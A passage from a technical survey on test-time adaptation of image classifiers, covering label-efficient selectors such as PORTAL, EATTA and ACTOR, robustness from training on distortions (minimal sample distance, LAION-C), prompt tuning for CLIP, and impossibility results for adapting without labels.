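3. It groups the inputs by the candidates' answers. For example, one group might contain all the images that the unchanged model calls a deer and the other candidates call a boar.
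4. It requests a label from the group where the answer should improve the choice most. A single label scores every candidate, because each of them has already classified that input.
5. It repeats step 4 until the remaining labels could not put any rival ahead of the leader, or until the possible gain in accuracy is worth less than the price of another label.
6. It uses the leader's predictions for the rest of the batch.

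Labelling an input on which all the candidates agree does not help to choose between them, because they are either all right or all wrong. PORTAL therefore requests labels for inputs on which they disagree. It also keeps its counts from earlier batches, so it may need no new labels if one candidate is already clearly ahead.

The stopping rule in step 5 imagines the best possible luck for a rival. For a group s, let w_s be its share of the inputs that still need a prediction and n_s the total count of labels so far, including small starting values. Let r_s and l_s be the counts for the classes that the rival and the leader predict. If the next k_s labels all favour the rival, its lead in accuracy will be

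F = Σ w_s (r_s − l_s + k_s)/(n_s + k_s)

where the sum runs over the groups in which the two candidates disagree. Suppose they disagree in one group, which makes up 20% of the inputs. Of 10 counts so far, 6 favour the leader, 2 favour the rival and 2 belong to other classes. With three labels left, F is at most 0.2 × (−1/13) ≈ −0.015. The rival can't overtake, so PORTAL stops. With five labels left, F could reach 0.2 × 1/15 ≈ 0.013, and another label might change the choice.

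#### Results on PACS and CIFAR

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the photographs and tested it on the other styles. New statistics with mirroring worked well when the styles arrived one after another or mixed together. It failed badly when the images arrived grouped by class, because the statistics of a one-class batch reflect the class as well as the style. The table compares the accuracy on this stream with results for severity 5 of the CIFAR benchmarks.

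| Stream | Unchanged model | New statistics and mirroring | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, grouped by class | 50.88% | 22.58% | 51.28% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.48% | 79.65% | 79.26% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.98% | 54.32% | 53.87% |

On PACS, PORTAL avoided a loss of 28 points but gained only 0.40 points over the unchanged source model. An operator who knew the images would arrive by class could have kept the source model and done without the labels. PORTAL is useful when the operator doesn't know this in advance.

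On CIFAR-10-C, adapting every batch was slightly better than choosing. PORTAL came within 0.39 points of it using about 612 labels for 150,000 images, or one for every 245. At 10 seconds per label, that is 1.7 hours of work. A simpler selector, which chose the images to label by how much the candidates' probabilities differed, needed 7,065 labels for almost the same accuracy (79.20%). PORTAL's stopping rule therefore saves a lot of labelling compared with other selectors, but always adapting needs no labels.

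Labels don't guarantee that a selector beats the unchanged model. On VLCS, which combines photographs from several datasets, always using one adapted candidate scored 11.26 points below the unchanged model, and an earlier version of the selection rule still scored 0.35 points below it. It is also hard to choose between candidates that perform similarly. For two of the corruptions, Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a random sample of 75 labels would lead to choosing the worse of two adapted outputs between 24% and 39% of the time.

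Labels gave a much larger gain when Zhang and colleagues also used them for training. On PACS streams that were not grouped in this way, they trained a correction to the network's class scores and updated it after each batch. With 393 labels per stream, accuracy rose from 59.68% for new statistics with mirroring to 72.64% when PORTAL chose whether to use the correction. Always using the correction gave 73.03%, even with labelled images chosen at random. Most of the value of these labels therefore came from training on them, which also supports simply collecting labels and retraining.

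### EATTA

PORTAL chooses between predictions, while EATTA uses labels to adjust the network itself. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) describes EATTA, which is designed to need at most one label per batch of 64 images.

EATTA first classifies the batch. It then adds a little random noise to each image's features and measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes. A large change suggests the image lies near the border between familiar and unfamiliar data, where Wang and Ding expect a single training step to teach the network most. EATTA requests the label of the image with the largest change, giving priority to classes it has not labelled recently.

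The network trains on this label and, at the same time, lowers the entropy of its confident predictions on the unlabelled images. The labelled image usually produces a much larger gradient, so the network could overfit to it. EATTA therefore weights the two losses by

γ₁ = 2‖g_u‖/(‖g_l‖ + ‖g_u‖) and γ₂ = 2‖g_l‖/(‖g_l‖ + ‖g_u‖)

where g_l is the gradient from the labelled image and g_u the gradient from the unlabelled ones. If their sizes are 9 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and each loss contributes a gradient of size 1.8. EATTA also averages the weights over time to keep them stable.

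The table shows the average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 when the corruptions follow one another and the network is never reset. ETA is a label-free method that lowers entropy only on selected images.

| Method | Labels | Labels per 1,000 images | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | None | 0 | 56.9% |
| EATTA | One per five batches | 3.1 | 59.0% |
| EATTA | One per three batches | 5.2 | 56.8% |
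| EATTA | One per batch | 15.6 | 53.8% |
| EATTA | Three per batch | 46.9 | 51.9% |

EATTA's error was 3.1 points lower than ETA's with one label per batch but higher than ETA's with one label per five batches, so using a few labels doesn't guarantee a better result than using none. Labelling one image per batch across the full 750,000 images at this severity would require about 11,700 labels, or 33 hours at 10 seconds each.

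EATTA gained more from how it trains on a label than from how it chooses the image. With randomly chosen images, weighting the two losses and averaging the weights reduced the error from 59.6% to 54.7%. EATTA's own choice of images lowered it only slightly further, to 53.8%. Choosing the images with the highest entropy, a common rule in other work on labelling, raised it to 61.6%. Wang and Ding argue that this happens because the network can't learn such difficult images in one step.

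EATTA only partly meets the demand for evidence. It uses the labels for training but does not check whether each updated network is better than the last, and most of the images still contribute through the entropy of the network's predictions.

### A frozen model with a memory of labels

A system can also learn from labels without changing its network. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACTOR, which stores labelled images and uses them later. It works with models such as CLIP, which give similar images similar features.

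If the model's prediction has low entropy, ACTOR accepts it. If the entropy is high, ACTOR looks up the two most similar labelled images in its memory. If they have the same label and are similar enough to the new image, it uses that label as the prediction. Otherwise it keeps the original prediction and requests a label, which can help only with later images. Once the budget runs out, ACTOR also accepts the nearest image's label if that class is among the model's five most probable.

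Across ten datasets, ACTOR raised the average accuracy of one version of CLIP from 61.94% to 70.67%. The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 44.25% to 80.63% on EuroSAT, which has satellite images in ten land-use classes, while the other nine datasets gained an average of 5.7 points. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the average rose only from 59.48% to 61.61%. A memory probably helps most when there are few classes, because a few labels can then cover all of them.

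Across 15 datasets, ACTOR was about 2.5 points more accurate than two methods that trained CLIP's text prompts on the same labels, and it added less than a millisecond per image. But its standard labelling budget in further experiments was 10% of the images, more than six times EATTA's rate of one in 64. For a camera that takes 10,000 images a day, that is up to 1,000 labels a day, or nearly three hours of work.

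Freezing the network makes errors easier to reproduce, as long as the operator also keeps a copy of the memory. But it may not satisfy a regulator, because the system's answers still change as the memory grows.

### The reply from the label-free side

Supporters of label-free adaptation can object that all these methods need a labeller within reach. PORTAL needs its labels before it finalizes its predictions for the current batch. EATTA and ACTOR can predict first, but their experiments assume that labels arrive quickly. In ACTOR's standard setting, a label is ready in time for the next image. A hospital that must immediately outline an organ on a scan from a new machine can't use such labels, and neither can a drone out of radio contact. A fixed model that abstains also needs someone to take over.

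Label-free methods also do well in some conditions. On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics with mirroring gained 22 points over the source model, and PORTAL's labels added nothing to that. In another of Wang and Ding's comparisons, where the network was reset to its source parameters whenever the corruption changed, ETA's error was 52.0%, slightly lower than EATTA's 52.4% with one label per batch. The comparison favours ETA somewhat, since a real device would need to detect when to reset.

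Labels can also mislead if they come from unrepresentative inputs. Suppose that adaptation improves accuracy by Δ, but the choice of images to label shifts the measured improvement by b. With m labels, the probability of choosing the worse option is approximately

Φ(−√m (Δ + b)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the standard deviation of a single comparison. Take a true improvement of 5 points, a bias of −8 points and σ = 0.5. The measured improvement is then −3 points on average, and the probability of a wrong choice is 62% with 25 labels, 73% with 100 and 88% with 400. More labels only make the operator more certain of the wrong answer. Such a bias can arise easily, for example if a satellite sends down only the images that its network ranks as important.

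Old labels can also be misleading. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues suddenly reversed which labels went with which patterns of predictions. A version of PORTAL that gave full weight to all its past counts requested no new labels and kept its old choice, and its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving less weight to older counts raised accuracy to 67.66%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested periodic checks, which request some labels even when the choice looks settled. In 92% of simulated streams, the selector returned to the best choice within ten batches of an abrupt change, using at most 120 labels per stream. In a harder simulation with 300 hidden groups of inputs and repeated changes, 100 labels were enough in only 64% to 80% of streams, depending on the change.

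## Can training cover the shifts met after deployment?

If training could prepare a network for every condition it will meet, operators would not need to adapt it or collect labels after deployment. Nobody can list all those conditions in advance to test this, so researchers train a network on some distortions and measure its accuracy on others. In the first such experiments, networks did poorly on the distortions left out of training. Networks trained on web-scale collections do much better, but they still fail on some distortions, and adaptation helps some of these networks.

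### Networks trained on one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compares people with networks on twelve kinds of degraded image. Both sorted the images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern, which limited them to a first glance. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on small colour changes but worse on the other distortions. Under strong noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture.

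The researchers then trained new networks directly on degraded images, one network for each distortion. These specialists beat people by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill did not carry over. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. (The comparison with people is informal here, because the laboratory experiment did not include salt-and-pepper noise.)

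Training a network on many distortions did not make it accurate on a new kind of noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image in their training, so a single network can handle many distortions. On the noise left out of their training, they reached only 11 to 14%, whereas a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

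These results are now dated. The networks learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, and each training image had only one kind of distortion. AugMix, which combines several image operations in each training image, later more than halved a network's error on CIFAR-10-C without training on the benchmark's corruptions. Training can therefore help with unseen corruptions in at least some cases.

### Minimal sample distance

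Mintun and colleagues explain the successes by similarity. Training on an alteration helps with corruptions that have a similar effect on a network's features. To measure this effect, they took a network trained without special augmentation and recorded how far an alteration t moves the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over a fixed set of images x:

f(t) = average over x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

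Here f̂(x) stands for the features of image x. They then drew a large sample A of the alterations that a training scheme produces, and found the one closest to the average effect of the corruption c:

d_MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The minimal sample distance is the distance between a corruption's average effect on the features and the closest effect of any single training alteration. Suppose that there are only two features and that a corruption moves them by (4, 0) on average. One training scheme always moves them by (2, 0). Another moves them by (4, 0.5), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4.5), equally often. The second scheme's average effect is (0, 0), which is 4 away from the corruption's, while the first scheme's is 2 away. But the second scheme has the smaller minimal sample distance, 0.5 against 2, because one of its alterations nearly reproduces the corruption's average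 effect. In the experiments, the minimal sample distance predicted errors well, but the distance between averages did so poorly.

To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and used every possible subset as a training scheme, giving 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each scheme, used 100,000 sampled alterations to estimate the distances, and compared these with the networks' errors on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. (It would be 1 if a smaller distance always went with a lower error, and 0 if the two orderings were unrelated.) For example, solarising adds bright pixels to an image, as impulse noise does. Schemes that included solarising came closer to impulse noise, and networks trained with them made fewer errors on images with that noise. Brightness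 was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between undamaged images.

The distance still correlated strongly with the error when the researchers did not train on the altered images and used them only to re-estimate an already trained network's normalisation statistics.

#### Deliberately dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, its gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the usual benchmark, ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and sparkles, and kept the ten whose effects on a network's features differed most from those of the ImageNet-C corruptions. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before looking at the results of any augmentation method, so they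 did not pick corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified and how much of each method's advantage over ordinary training remained on the new set.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
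| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all its advantage. The broader methods kept more than half of theirs, so their success on ImageNet-C did not come only from training on images that resembled the test corruptions. These are averages, and the gains varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on a regular wave pattern from 79.0% to 48.0%. On a corruption called "inverse sparkles" they lowered it only from 76.7% to 74.3%, so an operator whose lens produced a similar effect would have gained almost nothing.

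Networks whose robustness came from something other than augmentation were not consistently less accurate on the new set than on ImageNet-C. One, pretrained on Instagram photographs, misclassified 38.1% of the images in ImageNet-C and 39.2% of those in the new set. Three of the other four did slightly better on the new set. Training on large and varied image collections may therefore prepare a network more evenly for different shifts than augmentation with operations chosen by a developer.

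#### How much similar training data is enough

The minimum in the formula is also the best argument for robust training, because it explains why a small share of noisy training images was enough to keep errors on noise low. In a further experiment, adding many dissimilar alterations raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. Broad training therefore does little harm, and the networks that learned eight kinds of image at once also suggest this.

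Finding out which kinds of corruption are still missing from training is harder. People can't do this reliably by eye, since uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look alike, but training on one did not replace training on the other. The feature distance can also mislead. One of the new noises was far from ImageNet-C by this measure, although it works much like impulse noise and every augmentation method reduced the errors on it.

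### LAION-C

Training on web-scale data does not require anyone to list the degradations in advance, but it makes robustness harder to measure, because the training images already resemble those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two sets of images differ more. The distance from LAION, a collection of web images, was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own benchmark, LAION-C.

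LAION-C applies six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched moves random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes small patches of other photographs over it.
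- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues set the highest at the point where either people or a mid-sized network could only guess. At that intensity, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

They had 58 models and 19 people classify distorted images into 16 categories. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, classified 67.5% of the images correctly, averaged over all distortions and intensities. The best people scored 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the figure for the best people combines results from different individuals.

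The table gives the best scores for each distortion. The last two columns show one large model before and after further training on these distortions.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
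| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

People and models were close on the first three distortions, and the models were far ahead on the others. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise covered objects partly from scraps of background. The models also make different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with

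κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both are right on 60% of the images, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. The measured values reached no more than about 0.45, where 1 would mean errors on exactly the same images. A person's impression that a dirty picture is still readable is therefore weak evidence that a network can read it.

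The results are more encouraging for robust training than those of 2018. The best models classified two thirds of the images correctly, although they had probably never met the distortions in training. LAION-C excludes simpler distortions because current models coped with them, so the low scores are partly a result of that selection. It also uses mosaics, which no lens produces, so a model's score on them is only an indirect guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of dirt on a camera in the field.

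#### Whether a network can learn the distortions

A low score could mean that a distortion has destroyed the information in the image. Li and colleagues checked this by training a very large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs to which they had applied the six distortions. As the table shows, its accuracy rose on all six, from an average of 57.2% to 87.7%. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

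Most of the errors therefore came from a lack of suitable training. The model had already been trained on two billion web images, yet it still gained 30 points from training on the exact distortions, much as the specialist models of 2018 did. Li and colleagues caution that the retrained model may rely on cues peculiar to these distortions, and they do not recommend such training for general robustness. The gain does show how much accuracy adapting after deployment could recover, although the retraining used correct labels.

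#### Familiar distortions and smaller models

Some recent models have trouble even with distortions that look harmless. *VLM-RobustBench* tested four families of models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of distortion and strength. Enlarging a reduced image or warping an image elastically lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by about 8 points on average, and how bad an image looked did not reliably predict how many errors it caused. Resized images are common on the web, so the models probably saw many in training, which suggests that exposure to a distortion may not be enough to make a model robust to it.

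As with DINOv3, smaller models were less robust. The base-sized models that Li and colleagues list scored between 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. These models are smaller than EVA-G but still large for many remote devices. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet-C. At severity 5, three small CLIP-type models trained on 400 million to two billion images lost almost as much accuracy as a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A large model of the same type lost less than half as much.

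### Test-time prompt tuning

Adaptation is meant to handle the shifts that training doesn't cover, but it may not work on web-trained models. In 2020, re-estimating the normalisation statistics brought almost no benefit to networks pretrained on billions of images. CLIP can also be adapted by changing the written prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", which changes the classifier without changing the network.

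Test-time prompt tuning, which dates from 2022, does this separately for each image:

1. It makes many versions of the image (64 in recent comparisons) with random alterations like those in AugMix.
2. CLIP computes class probabilities for every version.
3. The method keeps the versions with the lowest prediction entropy.
4. It averages their probabilities and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt so as to lower the entropy of the average.
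5. CLIP classifies the image with the new prompt. The method then restores the original prompt for the next image.

With K versions kept, the loss is

L = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c, where p̄_c = (1/K) Σ_k p_c(x_k)

The first sum runs over the classes and the second over the versions. Tent averages the entropies of separate predictions, whereas this method takes the entropy of an averaged prediction, which also penalises disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, and one version gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. The prompt has to bring the two versions into agreement to lower that entropy. If the versions share a mistake, this method only makes the wrong prediction more confident, as Tent does.

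#### The TTA-VLM benchmark

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether later methods improve on this one. Many papers had copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, which had used different prompts and versions of CLIP. Sheng and colleagues reran 15 methods under the same conditions in a benchmark called TTA-VLM. Eight of the methods adapt to each image separately, and seven carry information from one image to the next.

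CLIP with a ResNet-50 averaged 55.84% accuracy on ten fine-grained datasets of subjects such as pets, cars, aircraft and textures. Prompt tuning raised this to 57.80%. The best method, ECALP, reached 59.38% by linking the images seen so far and the class prompts in a graph and spreading labels along the links. Three years of further work had thus added 1.58 points, and none of the newer single-image methods in the comparison beat prompt tuning on these datasets.

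The methods that did beat it all use earlier images from the stream. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, describe the common design, a cache of image features. The cache keeps the features of low-entropy images together with their pseudo-labels. A new image with features z then receives the scores

zW + A(zF)L, with A(s) = α exp(−β(1 − s))

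where W holds the text features of the classes, F the stored image features and L their pseudo-labels. The first term is CLIP's ordinary score. The second adds support for the classes of similar stored images, and α and β set how strong this support is and how quickly it fades as the similarity s falls. ACTOR's memory of labelled images works on a similar idea, but the entries in this cache can be wrong. With existing methods, the accuracy of the stored pseudo-labels declined as testing went on.

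Sheng and colleagues also tried the seven single-image methods compatible with SigLIP, a model with the same two-part design as CLIP but a different training loss. Without adaptation, SigLIP scored 73.89% on the fine-grained datasets. Prompt tuning raised this slightly to 74.12%, and the other six methods lowered it, one of them to 68.94%. But six of the seven methods helped on four shifted versions of ImageNet, which include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to be difficult. The best raised the average there from 67.34% to 72.44%. Adaptation can therefore still help a stronger model when the images have shifted.

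Adaptation also helped less when the model had additional training before deployment. When CLIP used a prompt trained on labelled ImageNet images, only one single-image method improved its fine-grained accuracy by more than a percentage point. Five of the six single-image methods tested on an adversarially trained version of CLIP lowered its accuracy, although ECALP raised it from 36.23% to 41.19%. In the earlier AugMix results, by contrast, robust training and new normalisation statistics worked well together, so whether training and adaptation work well together depends on the methods used.

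The gains in accuracy came with worse calibration. Sheng and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the fine-grained datasets, it rose from 5.70% for CLIP to 11.30% with prompt tuning and 32.21% with ECALP. An operator who passes low-confidence images to a person could no longer use the confidence threshold chosen for the original model.

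### Adaptation to corruptions in 2026

TTA-VLM does not cover noise, blur or fog, the corruptions that researchers first developed test-time adaptation to handle. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) filled this gap by comparing more than 20 methods on one version of CLIP and including ImageNet-C, which contains these corruptions. The table shows some of its results as average accuracy. "Shifted ImageNet" means the same four variants as before.

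| Method | What it changes | Shifted ImageNet | Fine-grained | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| Prompt tuning | The text prompt | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | The text features of each class | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| OnZeta | A running record of the stream | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| Tent | Scale and shift parameters | 57.55% | 64.29% | 26.94% |
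| DeYO | Scale and shift parameters | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

No method was best on every kind of shift. Prompt tuning had almost no effect on corrupted images, while DeYO, which lowers entropy only on selected images, gained 9.47 points on them but very little elsewhere. The researchers explain that noise and blur disturb the low-level features inside the image network, where the normalisation layers can correct them, while a new prompt acts only after those features have been disturbed. For sketches or unfamiliar kinds of aircraft, the difficulty is more in matching images to class names, so changing the text features or keeping a record of earlier images helps more.

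Much of the benefit of prompt tuning seems to come from looking at an image in many versions, which a fixed model can also do. ZERO, a method that skips the tuning and takes a vote among the versions the model classifies confidently, scored 60.93% on the shifted ImageNet sets, one percentage point more than prompt tuning. Raising the number of tuning steps from one to 20 increased accuracy on one dataset from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long.

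*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested outperformed unadapted CLIP under natural shifts. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that most methods did, but two prompt-tuning variants performed worse than unadapted CLIP on the shifted ImageNet sets.

#### Local Margin Restoration

In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues obtained larger gains on corrupted images. They noticed that when CLIP misclassifies such an image, the correct class often scores only slightly below the predicted one. Suppose an image of an elk has similarity scores of 0.27 for "deer", 0.26 for "elk" and 0.22 for "boar". Lowering the entropy would strengthen "deer" at the expense of "elk".

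Their method instead treats every class within 0.03 of the top score as plausible. It tries to increase the lead m of this group over its five strongest rivals, using the loss

L = log(1 + e^(γ − m))

where γ is the target lead. The loss is small once m is well above γ. As in Tent, only scale and shift parameters change. The method sets a lower target for classes that it has already reinforced often, and it corrects the final scores if one class becomes too common.

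At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the method raised accuracy from 24.52% to 36.08%, while Tent reached 25.15%. It improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions and still reached 34.66% when images arrived one at a time. On CIFAR-10-C it raised accuracy from 61.14% to 77.91%, but without the two safeguards against over-used classes, accuracy fell to 58.23%, below that of the unadapted model. Huang, Wang and colleagues also used different settings for CIFAR-10-C than for the other benchmarks, and an operator without labels would find it hard to know which to choose.

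Adaptation therefore still helps a web-trained model under heavy corruption, but it recovers only part of the lost accuracy. This version of CLIP classifies about 67% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy is 41 points lower on ImageNet-C, and DeYO recovered less than a quarter of that loss. Starting with a better model can improve accuracy more than adaptation does. On the ten fine-grained datasets, SigLIP scored 73.89% without adaptation in tests by Sheng and colleagues, while the best adapted CLIP model of similar size scored 69.39% in tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues. The two groups did not use identical set-ups, but the 4.5-point difference is larger than most gains from adaptation.

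### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would use one network small enough for the device and give it the best robust training available. Researchers would then test it on distortions from real sensors, such as scratches, condensation or failing pixels, after using a measure like the minimal sample distance to check that the training images contained nothing similar. They would have to choose the adaptation method's settings beforehand, using other distortions, so that the choice didn't depend on test labels, which a deployed device doesn't have.

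Testing whether training covers a distortion would require comparing the accuracy of the fixed network, the same network adapted without labels, and a copy retrained on labelled images with that distortion. If the fixed network came close to the retrained copy, the original training would have covered the shift. If it fell well short and adaptation closed most of the gap, the unlabelled inputs would have supplied what training missed. If adaptation left the gap open, the operator would need labels. LAION-C provides two of these figures for one very large model, 57.2% before retraining and 87.7% after. Running adaptation methods on the same images would show how much of that roughly 30-point gap they can close without labels.

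## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Unlabelled inputs reveal only the input distribution p(x), however many a device collects. The right correction also depends on p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels. Two different changes in conditions can produce the same inputs but require opposite corrections, so every label-free method depends on an assumption about what has changed.

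### A sensor that reverses the sign

Take the earlier one-feature classifier again, with its two equally common classes centred on −1 and +1, a spread of 0.3 and a threshold at 0. It is right on 99.96% of inputs. A fault then reverses the sign of every value:

z' = −z

The first class now centres on +1 and the second on −1. Because the classes are equally common and equally spread, the unlabelled values have the same distribution as before:

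p(z) = ½ N(z; −1, 0.3²) + ½ N(z; +1, 0.3²)

where N(z; m, s²) is the normal density with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean, the standard deviation and the average prediction entropy all stay the same, but the accuracy falls to 0.04%.

No label-free method can tell the two cases apart. It works from the source model and the unlabelled inputs, which are the same in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. Suppose this classifier has accuracy A when the sensor is healthy. The fault swaps the probabilities of the two classes at every value of z, so with the faulty sensor the accuracy is 1 − A. A method that repaired the fault would therefore ruin predictions from a healthy sensor. If an operator can't rule out either case, no label-free method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. A single label would almost certainly show which case holds, since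 the source model is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other.

New statistics corrected for the earlier sensor fault, z' = az + b, only because a was positive. The positive sign was an assumption about the fault that the unlabelled data could not have confirmed.

### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits of this kind for learners that have labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones. Test-time adaptation has less to work with, because it has the source model in place of the labelled examples, so the limits apply to it too. They studied three assumptions:

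1. The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
2. Some classifier of the kind under consideration has a low error under both the old and the new conditions.
3. The shift is a covariate shift, so the correct label for a given input stays the same.

The first two together are enough for learning to succeed. The third can't replace either of them.

One of their constructions shows why assuming covariate shift helps so little. Suppose the training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 1, all with the label 0, and the new inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. The two sets interleave, so their distributions are very similar, but the new inputs could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no input occurs in both sets, so no label has changed. For any learner, there is a labelling of this kind that gives it an error of at least one half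 with probability at least one half. Photographs are similar in that a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so knowing that old pictures keep their labels does not by itself determine the labels of new ones.

The positive result does not show that adaptation helps, because a model trained on the old data and left unchanged already succeeds when the first two assumptions hold.

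Ben-David and colleagues also show that using the new inputs can do harm. In one example, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The classifier may use only one threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of inputs above 0.9. The new inputs all lie above 0.9. A common method gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, which here changes the answer for them from 0 to 1. The learner sees the same data whether the labels in that range are still 1 or have changed to 0, but the method lowers the error from 100% to 0% in the first case and raises it from 0% to 100% in the second.

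#### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating how accurate a model still is under new conditions is in general no easier than adapting it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined from the old labelled distribution and the new inputs only if these, together with the assumptions about the shift, allow just one possible p(y|x) under the new conditions. Covariate shift meets this requirement if every new input could also have occurred in training, and so does label shift, but an operator has to know which of the two has happened. The result for covariate shift assumes that the distributions are known perfectly, whereas Ben-David and colleagues allow only finite samples.

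Suppose that a wildlife camera's summer images are 40% clear deer, 10% clear boar and 50% dark shapes, and that 80% of the dark shapes are deer. The network answers "deer" for every dark shape and is wrong on 10% of all images. In winter the images are 10% clear deer, 40% clear boar and 50% dark shapes. There are two explanations:

| What changed | Deer among the dark shapes | Error if the network still answers "deer" | Error if it switches to "boar" |
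|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: boar became more common | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Covariate shift: more boar and fewer deer came out by day | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The unlabelled images are the same under both explanations, so they can't show whether the network should switch.

Even so, estimates of accuracy are often good in practice. Garg and colleagues use labelled images from the old conditions to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. They then estimate accuracy under the new conditions as the share of new images above the same threshold. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, one version of this method was wrong by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. When the images showed new varieties of the known classes, the average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. With the reversed sensor, the method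 would give an estimate of 99.96%.

### When sensor noise satisfies the assumptions

New normalisation statistics work if the new conditions roughly rescale and shift each channel's responses in the same way for every class. Dust, dim light and many kinds of noise come close enough to this for the method to help. The method doesn't need the model's predictions to be correct. On the strongest impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C, the source model was wrong on most images, and new statistics still more than doubled its accuracy.

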